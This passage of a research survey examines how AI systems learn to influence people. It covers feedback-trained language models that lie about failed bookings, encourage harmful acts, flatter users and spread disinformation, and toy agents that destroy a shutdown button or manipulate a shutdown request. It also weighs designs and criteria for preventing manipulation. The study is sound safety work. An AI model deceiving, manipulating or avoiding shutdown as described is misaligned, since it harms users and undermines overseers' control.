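Concerns about learned influence first arose with recommender systems. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes a feedback loop in which a platform steers what users do, their behaviour shapes their preferences, and the platform learns from the result. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argued that recommenders trained over long horizons have a direct incentive to make users easier to satisfy, and studied remedies in simulation.

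Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn such behaviour. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and let it talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it to produce more of what had earned a thumbs-up and less of what had earned a thumbs-down. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

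- As a therapist, the model encouraged drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement.
- As a booking assistant, it hid failed bookings by lying, or tried to talk users out of the trip.
- As an adviser to people unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it agreed with users however extreme their views were.

The third setting is the closest to changing what someone wants. Simulated users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards, so the model was rewarded for leading them to it. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but defend its relevance by pointing to the therapy setting. When only 2 per cent of users there rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Training on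 added safety data barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Later experiments found similar effects with other models and audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The models did this even when instructed to stay truthful. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became substantially less honest on a standard test after training on feedback from simulated users, nearly 40 per cent of whom were biased.

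Real users might not reward the same behaviour as simulated ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. User feedback may therefore discourage such influence only when users notice it.

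Developers usually train with a preference model, which predicts human ratings, rather than directly on raw thumbs-up data. Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's preference model to select the highest-rated of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite distorting replies. Selecting answers this way did not change the rate of such replies much.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a common example of influence learned from feedback, although it may entrench opinions more than it changes them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which 11 models took the user's side in 48 per cent of moral conflicts, whichever side that was. Training on human ratings may not be the only cause. The same paper cites a study that found sycophancy in models before such training, though this did not replicate on OpenAI's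 models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence was observational and could not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm.

### Do people's preferences really move?

These incentives matter only if AI systems can change real people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9 and then discussed them with chatbots. One chatbot had instructions to argue for a stricter view of acts rated below 5 and a more lenient view of acts rated above 5. Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for the acts first rated below 5 and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 for those first rated above 5. Two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 7.0. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

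The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The acts discussed with the neutral chatbot started near the middle, so this drift could explain the difference between the two chatbots, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants did not notice the persuasion. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change moral judgements when told to, but it does not show that training teaches chatbots to try.

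Ordinary conversations with an AI can also affect people's priorities. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered study of 200 adults, some people discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others only read an AI-written answer to it. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns.

A longer study measured a preference that matters commercially. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI to have 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned the topics at random, and asked before and after whether participants would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal matters:

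| Topic of the conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Part of this change may be learning. In the team's shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI for five minutes found it more supportive than they had expected. The answers are also self-reports, so they do not show whom people later turned to. Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to have this effect. But a company that rewarded a model for continued use would be rewarding this change, whether people had learned more about the AI or had come to want human company less.

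Experiments suggest that recommenders can change people's political views. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a personalised ranking that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a field experiment on the social network X that randomly assigned active users to a chronological or platform-curated feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the curated feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, but did not affect party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

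The curated feed favoured conservative posts and political activists over traditional news outlets, which could explain the shift even if the platform gained nothing from it. Users who switched from the curated feed to the chronological one showed no comparable shift in the opposite direction. This suggests that the effect can last after people stop using the feed, as the theorem about long horizons assumes, and that turning a recommender off may not restore people's earlier preferences.

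## Designing agents without the incentive

Any recommender will affect its users' opinions to some extent, but its designers can choose which of its effects count towards its objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They train the agent on an objective that gives it no incentive to change users' opinions, rather than trying to specify which opinions a person should have.

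### Delicate states

The method starts by dividing the state of the world into a robust part *S* and a delicate part *Z*. A delicate state is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Farquhar and colleagues list five reasons why a reward may be hard to write:

- there is no ethical ranking of the state's possible values, or it would be wrong to codify one;
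- a ranking exists, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it;
- the agent could tamper with the reward, as when *Z* is the program that calculates it;
- the law forbids the reward, as it might if *Z* is a market price;
- the designers want to keep roles separate, just as judges may have to apply the law without regard to political consequences.

Leaving *Z* out of the reward is not enough if *Z* affects something that the reward does count, as opinions affect clicks.

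Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if *Z* is also stable, meaning that the agent's unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is stable but easy to manipulate to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling.

### Cutting the paths

For each decision, the method has four steps:

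1. Draw the causal influence diagram and mark the delicate state *Z*.
2. Delete the arrows through which the agent's present and later actions affect *Z*, including those that pass through *S*.
3. Choose a default action $\bar a$ and estimate $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$, the values *Z* would take if the agent chose it.
4. Pick the action *a* with the highest expected value of

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

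This is the utility if the agent takes action *a* now and follows policy π later, while *Z* develops as it would have under the default and everything else responds to *a* as usual. No path now leads from the decision through *Z* to utility, so by the graphical criterion the agent has no instrumental control incentive on *Z*.

Ana's assistant could best maximise her satisfaction by lowering her hopes. If her hopes are delicate and the default is to leave them alone, lowering them scores 0 and vaccinating 5 more people scores 5, so the assistant chooses the vaccinations.

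Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default value $\bar z$ of the delicate state *n* steps ahead:

| Method | Default value | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$ | A simulation of the world under a trusted policy $\bar\pi$ |
| State baseline | $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n}\mid z_t,s_t)$ | A rule for how *Z* usually develops |
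| Fixed state | $\bar z = z_t$ | A record of the present value, and little expected change |

The first is the most principled, and the other two are approximations. In all three, the default value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, because that dependence would bring the incentive back.

Experiments alone can't determine the true path-specific effect over more than one step. Suppose a recommendation makes a user more loyal, and loyalty affects both her clicks and her preferences. The objective combines her clicks as a more loyal user with the preferences she would have had as a less loyal one, and no real user is both. Designers can calculate the effect in a simulation, but elsewhere they need further assumptions.

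### A person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river. The agent has three actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, end | reward 1, end |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, end |
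| Barge | the person falls into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is delicate, so the objective holds it fixed at "on the path". Pushing the person then gains nothing, because the calculation still treats the short way as blocked. The agent takes the long way and earns 1.

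The agent still responds to changes it did not seek. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acted at random a tenth of the time. When it accidentally knocked the person into the river, it then took the short way. It averaged 1.43 on reward alone and 0.9 with a penalty of 11 for barging. An ordinary agent that barged on purpose averaged −1 with the same penalty.

If the designers had put that penalty into the reward, the ordinary agent would have compared 10 − 11 = −1 with 1 and taken the long way too. So an agent that shared the utility function of a principal who cared about the person on the path would need no special objective. The path-specific objective is for designers who know that their reward leaves something out but can't write it down.

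The path-specific objective does not make the agent careful, however. Suppose barging also let the agent take the long way faster, for a reward of 2. The agent would then barge, because this gain does not depend on where the person ends up and the objective does not count the harm.

### Drift without a motive

Farquhar and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation of recommenders that they adapted from earlier work. Neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user, and earned a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. This selection favoured networks that made their users more predictable.

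The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, since a recommender may fairly win loyalty by giving good service. They calculated the scores used for selection in three ways: with users' original preferences, with the preferences users would have had after random recommendations (the policy baseline), and with a rule under which each user's favourite topic became slightly more popular. All three slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

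But removing the incentive could not stop users' preferences from drifting in this simulation, because users came to like whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more because it showed each user the same topic more often.

Designers can show that a state is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that harms it, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no good way to prove that a state is stable. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand influences from many directions. The field experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, since a few weeks of a curated feed moved users' opinions. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a way the assumption could fail. The content that most interests a user, given her present views, might also radicalise her, so a recommender could radicalise her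 just by serving her present tastes.

### A proxy can restore the influence

The method can fail in a more troubling way when the delicate variable is closely tied to another. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives the example of a program that chooses a new player's first opponent in a mobile game and earns whatever the player then spends. The player knows that a longsword and a flashy, expensive mace are equally good. If a stronger opponent wielding the mace beats her, she comes to overrate it and wants to buy one, but she also starts to learn how to use it.

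To protect the player's ranking of the weapons, the designers tell the program to predict her spending as if her ranking had not changed. The program must then work out what someone would buy if she had learned to use the mace but still ranked the weapons equally. It has never seen such a player, because the same match changes both her skill and her ranking. Two explanations fit its data equally well. If the longsword costs 5 and the mace 20, they give these predictions:

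| What the program thinks determines purchases | After a match against the longsword | After a match against the mace |
|---|---|---|
| The player's ranking | 5 | 5 |
| The player's skill | 5 | 20 |

The program has no reason to choose the opponent with the mace under the first explanation, but under the second it manipulates the player as before. If the expensive weapon were a flashy sword instead of a mace, both matches would teach the same skill, and the objective would work as intended.

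In the comments on the post, one of the researchers who had proposed this kind of objective described such influence as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the problem is worse, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The diagram is correct in both cases, but the program's estimate of what happens when one variable changes and the other doesn't is wrong, and more data of the same kind would not correct it. Unusual players might supply the missing case, but they could also mislead the program. For example, an artist might keep her original ranking and buy the mace because it is beautiful, and the program could then treat everyone as it would treat her.

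### Earlier proposals

Several older designs also hold a delicate variable at a default value. The simplest is a frozen preference model, which scores a recommender by the user's original opinions. Carey and colleagues warn that the model must not include the effects of changed opinions, and suggest training it on data from users who each saw only one post.

A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post shows how this can work. A recommender plans a series of five links, and a user who doesn't click one leaves the site. She clicks a link about cats with probability 0.5 and a link about pandas with probability 0.4, but after reading about pandas once, she clicks every later panda link. Five panda links then earn 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat links earn 0.97. If the recommender's calculation holds her opinions fixed, the panda links earn 0.66, so it shows her the cat links.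 The reader also noted that a system that may learn from only one post per user has much less data and may make worse recommendations.

Farquhar and colleagues show that their framework covers several other proposals:

| Proposal | Delicate state | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | Their value at the start |
| Current-reward optimisation | The agent's reward function | The present function, even for judging later states |
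| Counterfactual reward | The reward function or the process of learning it | What it would have been under another policy |
| Decoupled approval | The system that produces the reward | Feedback on a different action drawn from the same policy |

Current-reward optimisation gives an agent no reason to rewrite its own reward function, because the agent judges the results of any rewrite by the function it has now. Under a counterfactual reward, the agent pursues the goal it would have learned if it had not interfered, as in the remedy from the example of the child choosing a career.

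When the delicate state is the principal's preferences, the choice of default also determines which of her utility functions the agent shares. Using a fixed state as the default gives the agent the initial-reward objective, while using a baseline gives it something close to the natural-shifts objective, so an agent with either default can still turn Derek into an unhappy poet.

### Indifference to shutdown

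The delicate variable can also be the principal's request to shut the agent down. When the request comes, utility indifference adds to the agent's utility the amount it expects to lose by obeying. For Ana's assistant, this would be 13.5 vaccinations a month. The assistant then gains nothing by preventing the request or by causing it.

Carey and Everitt explain that, until a shutdown request comes, such an agent plans as if one never will. Suppose writing handover notes means 1 fewer vaccination if the assistant stays on, but saves 10 vaccinations if Ana switches it off. The assistant considers only the first case, so it writes no notes. For the same reason, it might create other agents that would keep running after it shut down.

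Causal indifference corrects this. The agent considers both possible requests, but ignores its own effect on which one arrives. With *H* = 1 for a request to continue and *H* = 0 for a request to stop, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^N \mid \text{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^S \mid \text{do}(H=0)],$$

where $R^N$ is its normal reward and $R^S$ its reward for shutting down properly. If $R^S$ counts the value of the notes, they are now worth −1 + 10 = 9, so the assistant writes them. Carey and Everitt classify this as a path-specific objective, because it cuts the path from the agent's first action to the human's request.

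Neither design ensures that the request is a good one. Suppose the assistant learns that the manufacturer has recalled a vaccine. Telling Ana would help only by leading her to stop the delivery. A causally indifferent assistant ignores that effect, so it stays silent if telling her takes any time. An ordinary assistant with her utility function would tell her at once. Carey and Everitt also construct a case where manipulating the human gives the agent some reward apart from its effect on her request. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her and then obey her, but she sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown that she would have wanted. Her average utility is −1/4, whereas shutting down at once would have given her 0.

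Ignoring a real effect can also lead to very odd plans. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an early version of the idea, which she credits to Chris Olah. In her example, an agent scores points for paperclips if nobody presses its shutdown button, and for shutting down if somebody does:

| Action | Score if the button is not pressed | Score if it is pressed | Does this action lead to a press? |
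|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | no |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | yes |
| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 | yes |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | no |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and scores 9. An agent that ignores its effect on the button treats the chance of a press as given. If it expects a press, it prefers to shut down at once, but then the button isn't pressed. If it expects no press, it prefers to make 10 paperclips, but then the button is pressed. Its only consistent plan is to choose between the two with equal probability, since each then seems worth 5, though either one actually scores 0. This happens because the default depends on the agent's own policy. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such defaults in training because the usual guarantees that a learning algorithm will converge no longer apply.

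### What the principal gives up

If an agent's utility function is exactly the principal's, replacing it with a path-specific objective can never raise her expected utility and often lowers it, because the agent was already choosing the best available policy by her standard. Suppose the assistant can either teach Ana to read the refrigerator's log, which saves 6 vaccinations a month, or improve the booking page, which gains 2. Teaching helps only by changing what she believes. If her beliefs are delicate and the default is to teach her nothing, teaching scores 0 under the path-specific objective, so the assistant improves the booking page and Ana gets 4 fewer vaccinations a month than she would have from teaching.

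The designers could respond by protecting her wishes but not her factual beliefs, which would let the assistant teach her. But people's wishes often change with what they know, so the designers would have to separate two variables that usually change together, as skill and ranking do in the mobile game.

The same difficulty is worse for an assistant that treats depression. If the patient's mood counts as delicate, the objective scores every treatment by the mood she would have had without it, so a cure adds nothing to the score. Designers could instead reward the assistant for following an accepted course of treatment, but then it would have no incentive to change the treatment if the patient failed to recover.

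Sahbane and colleagues tested this loss in their two deception games by training the speaker with its influence on the listener removed. In the war game, the army learned to defend when strong and retreat when weak, which is the best honest policy. In the number-guessing game, the speaker can earn reward only by influencing the listener's guess. Without this influence, all its messages were equally good, so it learned nothing.

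They compared this with shielding. A shield starts from a policy known to be honest and accepts a higher-reward one only if a test finds no deception in any possible situation. Shielding reached the best honest policy in both games because it blocks deceptive influence and allows other influence. However, it needs a safe policy to start from and a usable definition of deception, and checking every situation is practical only in very small games.

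The path-specific objective is the better choice only if the agent's utility function is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose an ordinary assistant is worth 6 to Ana if it shares her utility function, but −50 if its function omits something and it manipulates her as a result. A path-specific assistant is worth 2 in both cases. If *q* is the probability of such an omission, the ordinary assistant has an expected value of 6 − 56*q*, so the path-specific one is better when *q* is above 1/14, or about 7 per cent. This assumes that Ana's beliefs are stable. If the path-specific assistant could also harm them by accident, the threshold for *q* would be higher.

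Someone also has to decide which parts of the state are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Their method needs a causal diagram of the situation and some way to observe the delicate state. Both are hard to get when that state is what a person believes.

### Pressure and evidence in language models

These problems are acute for language models, since most of what they do for people works by changing what people believe. A related method applies the same kind of counterfactual in the opposite direction, to the user's influence on the model. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, want a model's answers to respond to a user's evidence but not to her insistence. They gave models puzzles in which the correct probability of each answer was known, and a user then disagreed with the model. Her stated reliability in the puzzle determined whether her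 disagreement was evidence or only pressure. Under pressure alone, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 77 per cent of the time.

The researchers' remedy runs the model twice, the second time with a prompt that leaves out the pressure but keeps the evidence. They copy the model's internal activity in a few late layers from the second run into the first. In 300 test cases, the model then ignored pressure and responded to evidence essentially every time. Simpler methods tended to improve one ability at the expense of the other. For example, a model trained only to resist pressure almost stopped responding to evidence.

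This method changes how a model computes its answer but leaves its incentives unchanged, so it would not stop a model from manipulating its user. It shows that a counterfactual can block one kind of influence in a language model while leaving another intact. Yang and Yeung tested it on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and present the perfect score as an upper limit. A version that needs no second prompt resisted pressure 73 per cent of the time and responded to evidence 97 per cent of the time.

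The full method also needs someone to write the prompt without the pressure. This is easy when the pressure is a separate sentence, but it is often mixed with relevant information. For example, Ana might tell her assistant that its forecast is wrong and that she has run the clinic for twenty years. Her experience is evidence about the forecast, but mentioning it also pressures the assistant to agree.

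## Can causal structure tell persuasion from manipulation?

The assistant's messages to Ana can also mix evidence with pressure. Suppose it asks for a second refrigerator and she agrees. The assistant has an instrumental control incentive on her agreement whether she weighed its reasons or gave in to flattery. A finer causal test might distinguish these cases, but it would need an account of what manipulation is.

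### Accounts of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, review the main accounts and find no consensus. The philosopher Robert Noggle distinguishes three common ones, and Daniel Susser and colleagues defend a fourth:

- Manipulation bypasses reason. It changes what someone thinks or does without engaging her deliberation.
- Manipulation is trickery. It leads someone into a mistake, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear.
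- Manipulation is pressure. It pushes someone towards a choice without taking away her other options, as coercion would.
- Manipulation is covert influence. It exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making without her noticing.

Each account of manipulation faces apparent counterexamples. A moving story can bypass reason harmlessly, and flattery can manipulate without pressure. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence because guilt trips can work even on someone who sees exactly what is happening.

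The accounts also differ about the manipulator's intentions. Susser and colleagues require an intention to influence the person covertly, whereas the philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator has some aim and is reckless about how to achieve it. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation must be harmful. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, partly because changing a default takes effort. Some people consider this a beneficial manipulation, while others object that it overrides people's deliberation.

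Recent evaluations of AI systems define manipulation by its process. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these withstand the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is a special case of manipulation. On this view, manipulation always does some wrong, even when the result is good. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

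This difference matters for an agent that shares its principal's utility function. Such an agent influences Ana only when it expects her to gain, so almost nothing it did on purpose would count as manipulation under a definition that required harm. Under a process-based definition, its influence could still count as manipulation even if Ana gained.

### Five cases

A good test should give sensible answers in these cases:

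- A teacher shows a class the evidence that vaccines work, and a pupil who doubted it changes her mind.
- A therapist treats a patient's fear of needles by having him handle syringes every week until the fear fades. The patient asked for the treatment and knows how it works.
- Ana's assistant warns her that the refrigerator is failing and that the spoiled doses could leave forty children unprotected. This is true. It frightens her, and she has the refrigerator repaired.
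- The assistant wants a second refrigerator. It tells Ana three true facts in favour of buying one and leaves out two that count against it.
- The assistant praises Ana's judgement so warmly that she signs an order she has been putting off. The order is the best one available.

Most people would accept the teaching, the therapy and the warning. They would probably call the selected facts and the flattery manipulative, even though the flattery leads to a good choice. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) separates whether an influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong. To judge whether it is wrong, the paper considers who benefits, how vulnerable the person is, how much more powerful the influencer is, and whether the result can be reversed. The flattery could therefore be manipulative but only a minor wrong. The criteria below address only whether an influence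 is manipulative.

### Influence through the evidence

One candidate criterion follows from the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. It requires the agent's influence to pass through the person's assessment of the evidence. Let *D* be the agent's message, with 0 for saying nothing, *E* her assessment of the evidence, and *B* the belief, preference or choice that results. The criterion requires, for the message *d* that the agent sends,

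$$B_{0,\,E_d} = B_d.$$

The left-hand side is what she would have concluded if the agent had said nothing but her assessment had still been the one the message produced. If this differs from what she actually concludes, the message also affected her conclusion in some other way. This criterion permits only one path, whereas a path-specific objective ignores effects along chosen paths.

The teacher passes this test, but the therapist fails it because handling syringes reduces the patient's fear directly. The patient may have known all along that needles are safe.

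Whether the warning passes depends on how Ana's expected loss compares with the cost of repair. Suppose the refrigerator holds 100 doses and repairing it costs as much as 20 doses. If the warning raises her probability of a breakdown from 0.1 to 0.3, her expected loss is 30 doses, so the evidence alone would lead her to repair it. Her fear doesn't change her choice, and the warning passes. If the warning raised the probability only to 0.15, her expected loss would be 15 doses. She would then repair the refrigerator only because she was frightened, and the warning would fail.

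The selected facts pass, although they should not. Ana assesses the three facts correctly and acts on her assessment, but that assessment is one-sided because the assistant left facts out. The flattery fails if it only puts her in a mood to sign. If it also makes the assistant's arguments look stronger to her, it works through her assessment and passes.

One could also require her assessment to be sound. That would rule out the flattery that distorts it, and perhaps the selective presentation of facts. But the arrows in the diagram don't specify what sound reasoning is or how much of the evidence she is entitled to see, so someone would have to define both separately.

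### Acting without intending the change

A second candidate forbids the agent to intend a change in what the person believes or wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention with a test much like Carey's. An agent intends to affect a set of variables *O* by an action *a* if

$$\mathbb{E}[U_a] \le \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U_{a',\,O_a}],$$

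where *a′* ranges over a chosen set of alternatives, and no smaller part of *O* satisfies the condition. In other words, if the variables were certain to take the values that *a* gives them, some alternative would be at least as good. The agent also intends to affect each variable in the set.

The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons for an action. Suppose the effort of writing a report subtracts 1 from the assistant's utility, while informing Ana adds 5 and reassuring her staff adds another 5. Writing it yields 9. If Ana were certain to learn the facts anyway, not writing it would yield only 5, so the assistant would still write it, and informing her is not enough to explain the report. If both benefits were certain anyway, not writing it would yield 10, so the assistant would not write it. The assistant therefore intends both benefits.

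Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that when an agent intends to affect a variable, the particular outcome it intends is the best value it considers possible for that variable. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object with the example of a recommender that gets utility when a user watches. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which brings the most utility. The earlier definition then implies that the recommender intends the user to watch only when he is asleep, the one case it cannot influence.

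Ward and colleagues therefore define intention separately for each setting of the background variables. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of *O* in a setting if *O* belongs to a larger or equal set *Y*, and some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[U\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_{\pi\mid W}}\big].$$

On the right-hand side, the agent follows the alternative, but in the settings *W* the variables in *Y* keep the values they would have had under π. The setting in question must belong to *W* for every variable in *O*, and no smaller *Y* or *W* may satisfy the condition. Under this definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when its choice makes him watch.

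Forbidding intended changes would rule out all five test cases. Suppose a lesson takes effort worth 1 and the pupil's understanding is worth 10 to the teacher. Teaching yields 9. If the pupil were certain to understand anyway, not teaching would yield 10, so the teacher intends to change the pupil's beliefs. The therapist likewise intends to remove the fear, and the assistant intends each change that leads Ana to repair, buy or sign.

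The criterion also allows some manipulation. The recommender can show the user either content he already likes or something addictive, and he watches in both cases, as the recommender intends. The criterion allows the addictive content because, in this model, the recommender never changes his preferences.

A causal diagram alone cannot distinguish intention from an instrumental control incentive, because Ward and colleagues prove that both have the same graphical criterion. Intention adds information about the agent's actual reasons, so it can separate a planned change from a side effect. But *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that a language model may also pick up manipulative habits by imitating internet text, and these habits could harm a user even if the model has no plan to change her mind.

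It is also hard to find out what a system intends. Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test that fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the system then acts differently. They gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued when the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

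The test can give the wrong result when the added information changes more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach him. More likely, it refused because the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

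### Surviving disclosure

The covertness account suggests a different test, whether the influence still works once the person knows about it. Let *T* = 1 mean that she learns what the agent is trying to achieve, how, and what it has left out. The criterion is

$$B_{d,\,T=1} = B_{d,\,T=0}.$$

The pupil still accepts the evidence after learning that the teacher wanted to convince her. The patient already knows how his treatment works. Ana still repairs the refrigerator if the assistant explains that it mentioned the children to make her act quickly. But if she learns that the assistant left out two facts to get its way, she will probably want to hear them before buying anything. If it admits that it praised her to get a signature, the praise will probably lose its effect.

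The criterion can also distinguish between reasons for omitting facts. An assistant that omits trivial facts to save Ana time could tell her so, and she would have no reason to change her decision.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosure in an experiment where 488 people sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that named the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives, explained their possible effects, and tracked them through the conversation. These participants' beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the model's objective than those of participants without the interface. Disclosure therefore removed most of the influence, as the criterion predicts.

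However, all the participants talked to a harmful agent, so the experiment does not show whether people given the same treatment would still follow good advice. The interface also warned about possible harms, which gives people a reason to distrust an adviser regardless of its arguments. Ana might ignore a true warning about her refrigerator if it were labeled an emotional tactic.

Manipulation can also still work after it is disclosed. Citing earlier research, Smith and colleagues note that people sometimes recognise manipulation without changing what they do, and may even feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. For example, someone can know that her mother is guilt-tripping her and still cancel her holiday.

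### Endorsement before and after

The last candidate lets the person decide. Let θ₀ be her preferences before the influence and $\theta_d$ her preferences afterwards, and let *V* measure how she rates the agent's conduct and its results. She endorses the influence beforehand if

$$V_{\theta_0}(d) \ge V_{\theta_0}(0),$$

and afterwards if the same holds with $\theta_d$ in place of θ₀. Her rating can count how a change comes about, as her meta-preferences do.

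A pupil who wants to know the truth endorses the lesson both before and after it, just as the patient endorses his treatment and Ana endorses her warning. Ana would refuse in advance to let the assistant hide facts from her or flatter her into signing. But afterwards she may be pleased with the new refrigerator because she still doesn't know the hidden facts, and with the order because it was a good one.

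Endorsement afterwards is a weak test because the influence itself can cause the endorsement. Carroll and colleagues continue the story of Alice, who asked her assistant to keep her away from unhealthy food. If the assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, it may soothe her worries about her health rather than encourage better habits. She ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied with its help, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

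Requiring people to endorse a change beforehand can block changes they need, as the initial-reward objective does. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, so a chatbot bound by his initial preferences would encourage them. The patient with the fear of needles is an easier case because he already wants to lose his fear.

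### The verdicts compared

For the five cases as described, and with a warning strong enough to justify the repair, the criteria give these verdicts:

| Case | Common judgement | Through evidence | No intended change | Survives disclosure | Endorsed before | Endorsed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | acceptable | allows | forbids | allows | allows | allows |
| Therapist | acceptable | forbids | forbids | allows | allows | allows |
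| True warning | acceptable | allows | forbids | allows | allows | allows |
| Selected facts | manipulative | allows | forbids | forbids | forbids | allows |
| Flattery | manipulative | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids | allows |

Disclosure and endorsement beforehand both match the common judgement in every row. But neither would match it on a longer list that included guilt trips and Charlie's therapy. Requiring both would rule out the guilt trips that people would refuse in advance, but it would also rule out the therapy Charlie needs.

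### One model with two stories

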